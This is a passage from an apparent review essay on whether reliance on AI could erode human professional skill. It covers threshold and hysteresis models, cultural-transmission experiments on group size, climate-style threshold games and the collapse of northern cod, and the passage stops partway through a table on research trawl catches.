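Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argue that the model's conclusions depend on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues assume but do not measure. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely, since doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences, liability and reputations to protect. That seems right. At an elasticity of 4, halving the payoff from effort would cut effort by 94 per cent, which seems implausible in a profession with compulsory exams, though less so for someone deciding whether to learn how a spreadsheet works. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional standards make effort less elastic.

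Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring the response by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different dates and tracking what each team contributes in public. They warn that people may have moved their discussions to private channels instead of stopping them. Their study could show whether people withdraw, but its result could not be directly compared with the threshold of 4. They define elasticity as the response of effort to AI accuracy, whereas the threshold concerns the response of effort to its payoff.

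Their other main objection is that the basic model does not allow AI to create general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI may also help people publish more of what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a report.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of "synthetic data" to general knowledge each period. They consider this realistic where a machine can check the result, as in games, algorithm search and formal mathematical proofs. General knowledge can then no longer stay at zero, because AI keeps adding to it even if people don't. More accurate AI advice still lowers both the highest and the lowest level at which knowledge can settle.

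The collapse depends heavily on AI adding almost nothing to general knowledge. In the simplified example with an elasticity of 6, a 7 per cent fall in the payoff wiped out general knowledge. If AI adds 0.1 a period, about 6 per cent of what people were adding at the start, the stock settles at about 0.56 instead.

The extension is more reassuring about the survival of knowledge than about the survival of human competence. In the rescued example, AI helps maintain the stock of knowledge, but people contribute little more than a third of what they did before. Similarly, a library of machine-checked proofs adds to what a society knows, but mathematicians who rely on it may still lose the ability to construct or repair a proof themselves.

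People could also put the time they save into harder problems, but the model treats the effort they withdraw as lost. Kallel and El Louadi say that systematic evidence of such a shift would undermine the mechanism if the new work produced enough shared knowledge.

### When skill is needed to rebuild skill

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, concentrates on the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. People maintain this capacity by exploring, which includes diagnosing faults, testing alternatives and revising their work. If AI supplies the answer first, they explore less. Capacity, z, runs from 0 to 1 and changes according to this equation:

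dz/dt = ηsz^γ(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The amount of exploration is s. The first term is the capacity that exploration builds, at a rate set by η, and the second is the capacity that fades without it, at a rate set by ρ. The exponent γ sets how much rebuilding depends on existing capacity. If γ is above 1, the model shows the skill version of depensation, in which a group with experienced mentors and working routines gains more from an hour of exploration, per unit of existing capacity, than a depleted group does.

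In Battu's example, η is 4, ρ is 1 and γ is 2. Exploration is 0.85 without AI and falls by 0.60 as AI intensity goes from 0 to 1. The table also includes a version where γ is 1, so existing capacity gives no extra help.

| AI intensity | Lasting capacity, γ = 2 | Renewal threshold, γ = 2 | Lasting capacity, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
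| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0 | No high state left | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0 | No high state left | 0.25 |

At low AI intensity, the two versions are almost indistinguishable. With γ at 2, the high state disappears at an intensity of about 0.583 and capacity falls towards zero. With γ at 1, capacity stays at a quarter of its maximum even under full use of AI, and it recovers when people go back to exploring. To tell early which version applied, researchers would have to compare how fast depleted and well-staffed groups rebuild their skills.

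With γ at 2, the equation has the same form as the fishery equation with a critical population size. The renewal threshold corresponds to that critical size, and the high state to the carrying capacity. AI raises the threshold and lowers the high state. At an AI intensity of 0.5, capacity is still 0.71, but a shock that destroys about 60 per cent of it is enough to cause collapse, where previously it would have taken 95 per cent.

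The equation also gives a correction window for each remedy. Suppose capacity would halve in a year if nobody explored, and AI intensity jumps from 0 to 0.75. Cutting the intensity to 0.5 within about seven years would bring capacity back to 0.71, and removing AI within about thirteen and a half years would bring it back to 0.95. After that, recovery would need another measure, such as direct retraining.

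A loss of capacity may stay hidden because people still do familiar work well. Battu models routines as valleys separated by ridges. Capacity matters when circumstances change and people have to cross a ridge to reach a better routine. The chance of crossing falls exponentially as capacity shrinks. For a ridge of height 5 in the model's units, a drop in capacity from 0.95 to 0.71 makes crossing about a sixth as likely. Gradual erosion could therefore lead to abrupt failure when an organisation needs a new way of working.

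None of this follows if AI encourages exploration. Battu's example is a system that asks users for their own diagnosis before showing an answer. In the equation, such a system raises the high state and lowers the threshold. But people may still choose AI that saves them effort, because they get the immediate gain while society bears much of the later loss.

Firms can also lose their mentors by cutting the jobs in which novices learn. Enrique Ide's *Automation, AI, and the intergenerational transmission of knowledge* (2025) models this. As Acemoglu and colleagues summarise it, firms that automate entry-level tasks make it harder for experts to pass tacit knowledge on to novices, which can reduce long-term growth. A smaller intake alone would shrink a profession gradually, as in the invented profession without its training school. A renewal threshold also requires the depensation that γ represents.

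### A threshold that GPT-4 may already have passed

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, claim to know roughly where the threshold lies. They say that human capability collapses once AI capability reaches about 0.85, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Their model consists of two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

H is human capability, D is the share of tasks that people delegate, and K is AI capability. People learn at rate α on the tasks they still do and forget at rate β on those they delegate. The small number ε lets them relearn a skill from nothing. They delegate more when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate, and γ and δ set the strength of these two effects, respectively. This γ is unrelated to Battu's.

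The threshold comes from the assumption that people delegate more as they lose skill, which makes them lose more skill. For any K below 1, the equations have two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation. The full-skill state disappears only when K reaches 1, so the equations alone do not give a threshold of 0.85.

That number comes from simulations of 100 people over 200 steps. Average final skill is above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, but it is 0.59 when K is 0.85 and 0.16 when K is 0.90. Park and colleagues place the threshold where average skill falls most steeply as K rises. They explain that random variation pushes individuals into the low-skill state before the high-skill state disappears.

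The threshold probably also depends on the simulations' starting conditions, and if so, it cannot serve as a general limit on AI capability. Everyone in the simulations begins with a skill of about 0.8 and a tenth of their tasks delegated, so an AI above 0.8 is better than they are from the first step. According to the paper's supplement, a population in the model that starts at 0.95, with almost no delegation, stays near full skill for every K below 1.

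Park and colleagues estimate K for real AI systems by dividing their scores on four tests, covering knowledge, coding, medicine and law, by human scores. GPT-3.5 averages 0.57. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, averages 0.86, or 0.83 using a lower estimate of its bar exam score. GPT-4o reached 0.94 in 2024. By this measure, AI passed the threshold no later than 2024 and perhaps in March 2023.

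The absence of an obvious collapse in medicine or law since then does not refute the model, because skill takes time to fade and Park and colleagues treat test scores as upper bounds on real competence. But at the rates they estimate, a collapse would not take decades once people delegate everything. Their rate for medicine is 2 per cent a week, so a doctor who delegated everything would keep only about an eighth of the skill after two years. More likely, doctors have not delegated nearly that much, even to systems that pass medical exams. If so, exam scores are a poor guide to how close a profession is to collapse, and the share of work that practitioners hand over is a better one.

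The estimates of β are also weak evidence, because Park and colleagues take one decline from each of four fields and choose the rate that reproduces it.

| Field | Decline used | Period | Estimated rate of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with GPT-4 | 17 per cent | 4 sessions | 0.047 a session |
| Colonoscopy with AI | 21 per cent | 12 weeks | 0.02 a week |
| Satellite navigation | 30 per cent | 36 months | 0.01 a month |
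| Flying with autopilot | 38 per cent | About 240 months | 0.002 a month |

One adjustable number can always be set to fit one observation, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". For pilots, they treat the share who failed a test as the share of skill lost. They also say the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that compares a rate per session with a rate per month. When both are expressed per month, the colonoscopy rate alone is more than 40 times the rate for pilots.

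The main statistical test uses PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The average mathematics score in OECD countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. With technology adoption as an input, the model accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in the seven averages from this period, compared with 82 per cent for a straight line or an exponential decline and 88 per cent for logistic decay. On a standard measure of fit, logistic decay is only 1.7 points worse than the model, which is usually too small a difference to choose between two models.

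Park and colleagues then fit 102 scores from 15 countries. The model accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation, the exponential version for 96.1 per cent and separate straight lines for 98.1 per cent. But the model uses 3 adjustable numbers, compared with 16 for the exponential version and 30 for the straight lines. The model therefore does best on a measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers.

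This is a fair argument for a compact description of the data, but it is not evidence for or against a threshold. The fit uses only the first equation, with each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Because delegation is then set from outside the model, the feedback that creates the collapse is missing, and the equation has only one stable level of skill for each level of adoption.

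The trend lines did not use data on internet use, so a better comparison would be with a simple model in which scores fall in proportion to it. The pandemic may also explain part of the decline, since 17 of the 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, when schools closed. Taken literally, the fitted rates imply that a country where internet adoption stays at 90 per cent will lose almost all its mathematical skill over centuries. The data end in 2022, so they mostly reflect phones and the internet, not generative AI.

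Park and colleagues' equation does not support their further claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover. The supplement puts the time needed to get from zero to half of full skill, with all AI removed, at about 2,000 units. Solving the equation with the same values gives about 92, because relearning speeds up once people have some skill. The main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. In the model, people can relearn, but they stay in the low state because they keep delegating.

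Enforced practice raises skill in the simulations, though by less than the paper's summary suggests. At a K of 0.90, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises lasting skill by 92 per cent, from 0.159 to 0.305, which is still less than a third of full skill. Requiring two fifths raises it to 0.528.

The paper also tests the idea that people will use the time AI saves them to build another skill. Total skill rises a little while AI is good at one skill and poor at the other, but both skills collapse when AI becomes good at both. This weakens the hope that people will always move on to harder problems, although the result assumes that AI eventually does the harder work well enough for people to delegate that too.

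### Why it can be harder to go back

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) and *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) model people who copy colleagues who seem to be doing better. The payoff from unaided work is proportional to skill and equals 1 for an expert. The payoff from AI-assisted work is the same for every user. The models are closely related, but Lambiotte developed his independently.

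As people use AI, their skills fade and unaided work becomes less attractive, which encourages more people to use AI. But work done with similar tools becomes more alike and loses value, which discourages AI use. Frigerio and colleagues call this second effect crowding. Their simplest model treats people who work unaided as having average skill. In that model, a population can settle in either of two stable states only if the loss of skill outweighs crowding by a large enough margin.

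In the main example, universal use would lower the value of AI-assisted work by 0.25. As the basic benefit of AI rises, few people adopt it until the benefit reaches 0.925, when nearly everyone does. If the benefit then falls, they keep using AI until the benefit drops to 0.325. At a benefit of 0.6, the same population could be skilled and independent or unskilled and reliant on AI, depending on its history.

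Lambiotte shows why returning to independent work is so much harder than adopting AI. Without crowding or random experiments, experts start to adopt AI only if it is worth more than 1. Suppose instead that everyone relies on AI and one person tries to work without it. That person starts with almost no skill and improves with practice, but may give up at any time. Independent work spreads only if each such person wins over more than one colleague, on average, before giving up. In the model, this happens if the person's average skill while persisting is worth more than AI-assisted work.

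The threshold for returning to independent work therefore depends on how fast people relearn. If they reconsider their choice about once a week and relearn over about five weeks, independent work spreads only when the payoff from using AI is below 0.32. If they relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49. How fast skills fade does not affect the threshold, because a fully reliant population has already lost them.

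A population becomes reliant more easily when skills erode faster relative to relearning. When the payoff from AI is 0.6, the tipping point is 71 per cent adoption if skills fade half as fast as people relearn them, 59 per cent if they fade equally fast and 48 per cent if they fade twice as fast. These figures assume that skills have had time to adjust to people's habits. Tools that keep users mentally engaged would help prevent reliance, but a population already reliant needs faster retraining.

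The outcome also depends on who has the remaining skill, even when average skill and AI adoption are the same. Suppose that 7,000 of 10,000 people use AI, 6,000 are fully skilled and 4,000 have no skill, and the payoff from using AI is 0.6. Lambiotte's results imply that the population returns to independent work if the skilled people are all 3,000 non-users and 3,000 of the AI users, but that everyone ends up using AI if they are 1,200 of the non-users and 4,800 of the AI users. A skilled non-user has about three times the influence of a skilled AI user, because others can see unaided work succeed and the non-user's skill isn't fading.

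This makes monitoring based on average test results less reliable. In this set of simulations, average skill at the start correctly predicted the outcome in 86 per cent of runs. Lambiotte's best approximation, which also included how skill was divided between the two groups and how much it varied among non-users, was right in 97 per cent. A profession would need to test AI users and non-users separately, without AI, to get the same information.

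A temporary rise in the payoff of AI can make reliance on it permanent. In this version of Lambiotte's model, 2 per cent of people's decisions are random experiments. The population starts out mostly independent, and the payoff of AI rises from 0.6 to 1.2, as it might during a period of low prices, before returning to 0.6. When the higher payoff lasts 15 weeks, none of the 20 simulated populations stays reliant on AI afterwards. When it lasts 16 weeks, 6 of them do, and when it lasts 17 weeks, all of them do.

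Lambiotte defines the critical duration as the length of discount at which half the populations stay reliant on AI. It is about 16 weeks when skills fade as fast as people relearn them, 37 weeks when they fade at a quarter of that speed, and 11 weeks when they fade four times as fast. Up to this point, ending the discount is enough to restore independent work. After it, independent work returns only if AI's payoff falls below about 0.48, much lower than it was before the discount.

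The weeks are only an illustration, since Lambiotte has not fitted the model to data. The results depend on how long relearning takes compared with how often people reconsider. If they reconsider once a year and relearn over five years, the same calculation gives a critical duration of 16 years. If they reconsider every week but still need five years to relearn, nearly everyone gives up before becoming good enough to impress a colleague, so a reliant population returns to independent work only when AI is worth less than about 1 per cent of an expert's work.

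Crowding can remove the hysteresis. With weekly decisions, five weeks of relearning and no random experiments, this happens if universal use lowers the value of AI-assisted work by more than about 0.68. Some people then use AI while others work unaided, and the balance shifts gradually as the benefit changes. Frigerio and colleagues find that making AI output more varied can make widespread use harder to reverse, because it removes a reason to work without AI.

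The result also depends on people copying success without considering their own skill. Someone who has used AI for years may copy an expert's decision to work unaided, earn very little and give up. The model leaves out the possibility that an employer could foresee this and pay people while they retrain. Hysteresis also weakens if AI works better when the user is skilled. In one of Lambiotte's tests, the range of AI payoffs with two stable states is 0.24 wide when skill adds nothing to AI-assisted work, and 0.05 wide when skill adds 40 per cent as much to AI-assisted work as it does to unaided work.

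## Laboratory experiments on group size and uncertain thresholds

Anthropologists developed an equation for how a craft declines, and psychologists have since tested it on students who tied knots and folded paper planes. Other researchers have run games in which a group must pay to prevent a shared loss. The first kind of experiment addresses the risk that a profession has too few members to pass its skill on, while the second addresses the risk that it has enough members but each leaves the work of maintaining the skill to others.

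### Copying the best practitioner

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, tried to explain why Tasmanians had such simple tools when Europeans arrived in the 18th century. Rising seas had cut them off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. They had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets and boomerangs. Part of the gap arose because Tasmanians lost tools they once had. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone ones in layers from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared.

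In Henrich's model, each newcomer tries to copy the most skilled practitioner. Copying is imperfect, and the most likely result falls short of the original by an amount α. Results also vary, by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners end up better than the person they copied, through luck or a successful experiment. A large group has more of these lucky learners. The average skill of a group of N people changes in each generation by:

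−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The formula combines two gaps. The best of N practitioners is typically ahead of the average by β × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The average copy of that person's skill is worse than the original by α − 0.577β. (The 0.577 comes from the lopsided curve that Henrich uses for learners' results.) Skill holds steady when the two gaps are equal, which gives the critical number of practitioners:

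N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is five times β, the critical number is about 83. If the skill is harder to copy and α is seven times β, the critical number is about 616. The table shows the change in average skill per generation for both cases, in multiples of β.

| Practitioners | Easier skill (α = 5β) | Harder skill (α = 7β) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 500 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| 100 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
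| 83 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 50 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| 25 | −1.2 | −3.2 |

This is a threshold in the number of people, but crossing it causes only a slow loss. A profession that shrinks from 84 members to 82 goes from a barely perceptible gain in skill to a barely perceptible decline. Halving the group lowers the change in skill per generation by about 0.7β, whether the group goes from 1,000 to 500 or from 50 to 25. If the group stays at 50, skill falls linearly, by half of β per generation. Henrich expects the losses to "proceed fairly gradually" until people settle for simpler tools that are easier to copy.

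The model has no hysteresis either, since the same equation governs both decline and recovery, but recovery can be very slow. A group of 50 practitioners loses about 5β of skill over ten generations. If the group then grows to 100, it needs 28 generations to regain that skill. If it grows to 200, it needs only six.

Skill would collapse only if its loss reduced the number of practitioners. Henrich's equation takes that number as given, though he notes that population and technology affect each other. In a profession, poor work might drive away clients and recruits, leaving fewer people to learn from and making the work even worse. That loop could create a renewal threshold.

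The relevant group size is also smaller than the headcount, because it includes only people whose skill learners can observe and copy. If senior staff do most of their work with AI, a firm of 200 might offer its trainees 50 people to learn from. Learners also have to recognise who is good. If they copy colleagues at random, they don't benefit from the best practitioner's lead, and the easier skill falls by 4.4β per generation however large the group is. AI could push a profession toward random copying by making everyone's finished work look equally competent. But AI might also help if recordings and good tutoring software make skills easier to copy. Cutting α from 5β to 4β would lower the critical number from 83 to 31.

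### Nets, knots and paper planes

Maxime Derex and colleagues ran one of the main tests of group size in 2013. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes how they recruited 366 male students to play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students saw how to draw a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net, then had 15 rounds to copy or improve the designs. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that improvements came more often in larger groups.

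The harder skill also survived better in larger groups. The table uses figures from *Derex et al. reply* (Derex, 2014), which estimates that a player alone would have had a 20 per cent chance of still making nets in the last round. The final column uses this estimate to show how many groups would have kept the skill if players had no influence on each other.

| Group size | Groups with a net-maker at the end | Share of groups | Share expected by chance |
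|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 15 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 7 of 12 | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 11 of 12 | 92% | 97% |

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Derex replied that their method works only if players behave independently of their group, which is the point in dispute. In his own analysis, individuals in larger groups were slightly more likely to make nets, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

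The last two columns of the table are so close that the experiment gives little reason to think people learned better in large groups. A large group was simply more likely to include someone who had kept the skill. This protection is still useful, and it weakens gradually as a group shrinks, with no threshold. But it is weaker when a service needs several skilled people. If each person has the same 20 per cent chance of keeping the skill, a group of 16 is almost certain to include at least one net-maker but has only a one-in-five chance of including at least five, the number of surgeons the hospital rota needed in the earlier example.

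Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) used chains of learners, in which each "generation" learned from the one before. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, some chains had a single newcomer learning from one predecessor, while others had five newcomers who could each learn from five predecessors. Over ten generations, people became better at using image-editing software in the chains of five but not in the chains of one.

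Their other task, tying complex knots, is the closest of these experiments to deskilling because the first generation were trained experts. Skill declined along the chains, and it declined faster when each learner had only one person to learn from. So access to several practitioners slowed the decline of an existing skill as well as helping people build a new one.

Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar result with jigsaw puzzles in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*. Among their 80 participants, performance improved along the chain when learners had three people to learn from, but not when they had one.

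*Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* (Caldwell and Millen, 2010) reports a different result from an experiment with paper planes. It used 30 chains of ten people. Each person watched others for five minutes, then had five minutes to build a plane that would fly as far as possible, with a bonus of 10 pence per metre. Depending on the chain, people could watch one, two or three builders. Flight distances increased along the chains where people could watch one or two builders, but the increase with three was too small to rule out chance. Overall, the three versions did not differ significantly.

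Caldwell and Millen suspect that the people with three builders to watch had too little time. To keep building time equal, they had to replace someone in those groups about every 100 seconds, and each finished plane stayed on display for only five minutes. They do not conclude that having more builders to watch is harmful.

The task may also have been too easy. In Henrich's equation, a chain with only one builder to copy at each step can improve only if the average copy is better than the original, and the one-builder chains did improve. Most students already have some idea of how to fold a plane. A large group protects a skill more when the skill is hard to copy, so this result is weak evidence about surgery or shipbuilding.

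Caldwell and Millen's experiment suggests that having many people to learn from can have drawbacks. Their participants had to take in everything at once, whereas learners in several of the experiments that favoured large groups could pick out the most successful person and ignore everyone else. A trainee with access to a hundred colleagues still needs time with the right one, so an employer that cuts supervision hours could lose skill even if it keeps all its experts.

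### When everyone copies the same answer

More contact isn't always better, even with enough time. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), participants combined ingredients to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, the participants were 144 students in groups of six.

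Players had 72 attempts. Good combinations unlocked better ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies required discoveries from both. In half the groups, each player saw the other five players' remedies after every attempt. The other groups were each split into three pairs, and from the halfway point a player occasionally visited another pair.

The fully connected groups were ahead at first. Players usually adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. On average, these groups reached their best remedy after only 35 attempts. None of the 12 fully connected groups completed both paths, while seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both and then combined the discoveries.

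Derex and Boyd point out that ingredients were easy to learn in their game, whereas small isolated groups outside the laboratory are more likely to lose skills. They therefore expect an intermediate amount of contact to be best. This suggests a risk for professions that counting their members would not reveal. If every hospital takes its methods from the same AI system, thousands of doctors might provide little more variety than one well-connected group, and a method that nobody uses any more cannot serve as a fallback. The experiment didn't test this, and an AI that suggested different methods to different users could increase variety instead.

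### The dispute over Tasmania

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects Henrich's explanation. Its main objection is that people in small societies do not generally learn from the most skilled person available. Many ethnographic studies find that they learn mostly from parents. In simulations where learners copied only a parent or followed the majority, group size did not affect skill. When learners copied at random, group size mattered only within a certain range.

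Vaesen and colleagues also object that in the model, people can't counteract decline. A group that has lost its best fishers can practise more. If its catch with nets falls from 100 fish a day to 90, it might also trade for food, eat something else or accept the smaller catch, whereas Henrich assumes that it will switch to a simpler technique.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that the original paper already allows for learning from parents. Its equation multiplies the change in skill by the share of learners who copy the best practitioner. If a fifth of learners did so, a group of 50 would lose 0.1β per generation instead of 0.5β, and the critical number would still be 83. Henrich and colleagues also argue that the studies their critics cite describe a mixture, in which children first learn from their parents and later update their skills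 by copying someone more successful.

That answers the objection that nobody copies only the best. But the calculation implies that children learn from their parents without loss, which is hard to accept for a difficult skill. If parents' lessons are as imperfect as any others, the critical number rises, because learners who copy someone ordinary are unlikely to match the best. If half of the learners copy the best, the group may need up to about twice as many practitioners. Similarly, most professional trainees learn from whichever supervisor they get.

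Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that among 40 farming and herding societies, those with larger populations had more varied and more complex tools, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages. A comparable study of 34 hunter-gatherer societies found no relationship. Henrich and colleagues respond that the studies that found no relationship counted everyone in a census, while the theory concerns people who share information. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because researchers rarely know who learned from whom in the past.

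The Tasmanian case remains contested. Some archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up clothing or fishing because these were no longer worth the effort. Henrich responds by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a similar but colder climate and also hunted seals, but kept their nets, sewn clothing and bone-tipped arrows, which took 14 steps and seven tools to make. The Fuegians had at least twice the population and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison makes climate a less likely explanation, but two societies can differ in many ways besides the number of people to learn from. The researchers' 2016 reply to Vaesen and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper.

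Even if Henrich is right, Tasmania is an example of slow loss, since bone tools took thousands of years to disappear. They remained absent until Europeans arrived, but this does not demonstrate hysteresis, because the supposed cause, isolation, continued throughout that time. Henrich argues that Tasmanians may have repeatedly reinvented lost techniques, then lost them again because there were too few learners. He also mentions the Banks Islands in the Pacific, where people had lost the ability to make canoes. By the mid-19th century, people on the largest island were gradually regaining it, though their canoes were still crude.

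A shrinking group can protect its skill by practising more, and for a modern profession this may matter more than the argument over Tasmania. If a profession shrinks because AI does the work, its members will probably practise less unless employers set aside time for it. The profession could then lose both its teachers and the extra practice that usually compensates for losing them.

### Paying to stay above a threshold

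In all of these experiments, the researchers decided how many people a learner could watch, but in a real profession someone has to pay to keep that number up. Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a game about climate change with the same structure. Six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds they could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group had to raise €120 in total. If it fell short, the students risked losing everything they had left.

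If every student paid an equal share of the target, €20, each was guaranteed to keep €20. The table compares that with the average outcome when nobody pays.

| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Average kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, refusing to pay was sensible. When it was 90 per cent, every student would have been much better off if the group had met the target, but half the groups still failed, most of them narrowly. The students all knew the exact target. It was a provision threshold, so a fund of €118 left the group in as much danger as an empty one.

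In experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), groups of ten had to contribute a threshold amount to avoid a shared loss. When players knew the threshold, most groups reached it, and making the size of the loss uncertain changed little. But when players knew only a wide range in which the threshold might lie, cooperation collapsed and groups contributed far too little to avoid the loss.

McBride's point about pivotal contributors explains the difference. Suppose a unit of contribution costs €1 and each player loses €15 if the group falls short. When the group has contributed just enough to meet a known threshold, every player knows that holding back one unit will cause the loss, even if its size could be anything from €10 to €20. But if the threshold could be any of 20 equally likely values and the group has contributed enough to cover them all, holding back one unit saves a player €1 and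 costs only 75 cents on average.

With only ten possible values, the same player would save €1 by not paying but lose €1.50 on average, so paying would be in their interest. The dividing line in this example is 15 values. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) varied the width of the range and found a similar divide in behaviour: groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost always failed to when it was wide.

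Narrowing the estimate of how many practitioners a profession needs from "between 20 and 200" to "between 50 and 150" would therefore be scientific progress, but it might not change anyone's behaviour. A regulator could avoid this problem by setting a minimum itself, for instance by closing any emergency unit with fewer than five surgeons who can operate without AI. Hospitals would then know exactly how many such surgeons they had to keep, even if the true safe number was uncertain. The minimum would have to err on the high side, because a group that aims for a known target tends to stop there.

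The comparison is closest where several employers share a pool of specialists and each would prefer the others to train them. It is weaker where one employer both pays for the training and suffers from the shortage, because that employer cannot rely on others to pay.

### From an afternoon to a career

The group-size experiments make it plausible that a hard skill is lost faster when there are fewer skilled people to copy, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast a profession would lose one. A "generation" in Caldwell and Millen's chains lasted minutes, and the participants were beginners throughout. A surgeon has years of practice, may keep old habits for a long time and can refresh them before they disappear. No group had more than 16 members, so a critical number of 83, or 616, was far outside the range tested.

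The choice of task also affects the result. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* describes a study in which people learned to tie knots from finished examples, from pictures of each step or from a person who could already tie them. A teacher helped with the most complex knots but made little difference to simple ones. Experiments with easy tasks therefore tend to understate how much a profession loses when it loses its teachers, especially where much of the skill is tacit.

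Passing on a skill takes time, which some experimental designs leave out. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a 2024 study with 570 participants, compared chains of four learners with individuals who each did four sessions on different days. Chains and individuals had the same number of 25-minute sessions, but each new person in a chain had to start by learning what the previous one knew. The comparison is useful to employers, who can often choose between retaining experienced staff and replacing them.

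Loss aversion and trust probably affect managers as they do players in the threshold games, but the games simplify the decision. Players faced one clear danger, with a fixed deadline and small sums of money. A hospital manager deciding whether to pay for staff to practise without AI has other uses for the budget, may have left the job before any harm appears and can hope that the software will improve.

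The largest gap in the group-size experiments concerns collapse, because they can show that a skill declines but not whether the decline has a renewal threshold. Participants couldn't leave because their group's work was getting worse, and the experimenters supplied a new learner on schedule however poor the last one had been. That ruled out the loop in which lost skill drives people away and so causes further loss. The experimenters also didn't restore the number of models to learn from after a decline to see whether skill came back.

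None of these experiments involved an AI assistant either. A direct test could start with trained knot-tyers, as Muthukrishna and colleagues did, and give some chains software that guides each step. After several generations, the experimenters would remove the software and measure what people could still do. They could then bring expert teachers back into some chains at different points and let participants choose whether to keep practising. If the same amount of teaching restored the skill early on but not later, that would be evidence of a closing correction window.

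## What fisheries and ecosystems show

Fishing fleets have accidentally reduced many fish stocks to a small fraction of their former size. Governments then cut the catch, and biologists recorded what happened next. Their records show how often real populations behave as the threshold models predict. No laboratory has run a similar experiment on human competence, in which a group's skill is reduced and researchers then try to restore it.

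### The collapse of northern cod

According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), the northern cod off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock shrank until the late 1970s, recovered in the 1980s and collapsed in the early 1990s. Canada declared a fishing moratorium in 1992, although small inshore fisheries continued in most years. The spawning stock, the total weight of fish old enough to breed, kept falling until 1995.

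Estimates of the northern cod stock's size before the collapse depend on the model. *Assessment of the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Regular, Skanes and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that imply an average of between 575,000 and 770,000 tonnes in the 1980s. By 1997, fisheries scientists counted northern cod among the stocks that fishing had reduced to less than 1 per cent of their original size.

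Biologists still disagree about the cause of the collapse. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* reviews the evidence and attributes the collapse to overfishing alone. But the government's current model suggests that deaths from other causes also rose sharply. Before the collapse, less than a third of older cod died of natural causes each year. Around 1992 to 1994, the estimated rate was high enough to kill 92 per cent of them in a year. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, a small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. Some of the extra deaths may have been unreported catches, though the model is meant to allow for these.

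The stock kept shrinking after most fishing stopped. It may have fallen below the level at which it could renew itself, but cold water and hunger could have caused the same decline even if it had not.

### Why catch rates stayed high

Commercial catch rates rose while the stock was collapsing because skippers go where the fish are densest. Research vessels, which trawl across the whole area, got different results. The table shows these results, taken from *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, along with a hypothetical catch for each type of tow.

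| Catch in a research tow | Share of tows, 1981 | Share of tows, 1992 | Hypothetical typical catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% | 30 kg |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% | 250 kg |
| Over 500 kg | about 1.5% | about 1.5% | 1,000 kg |

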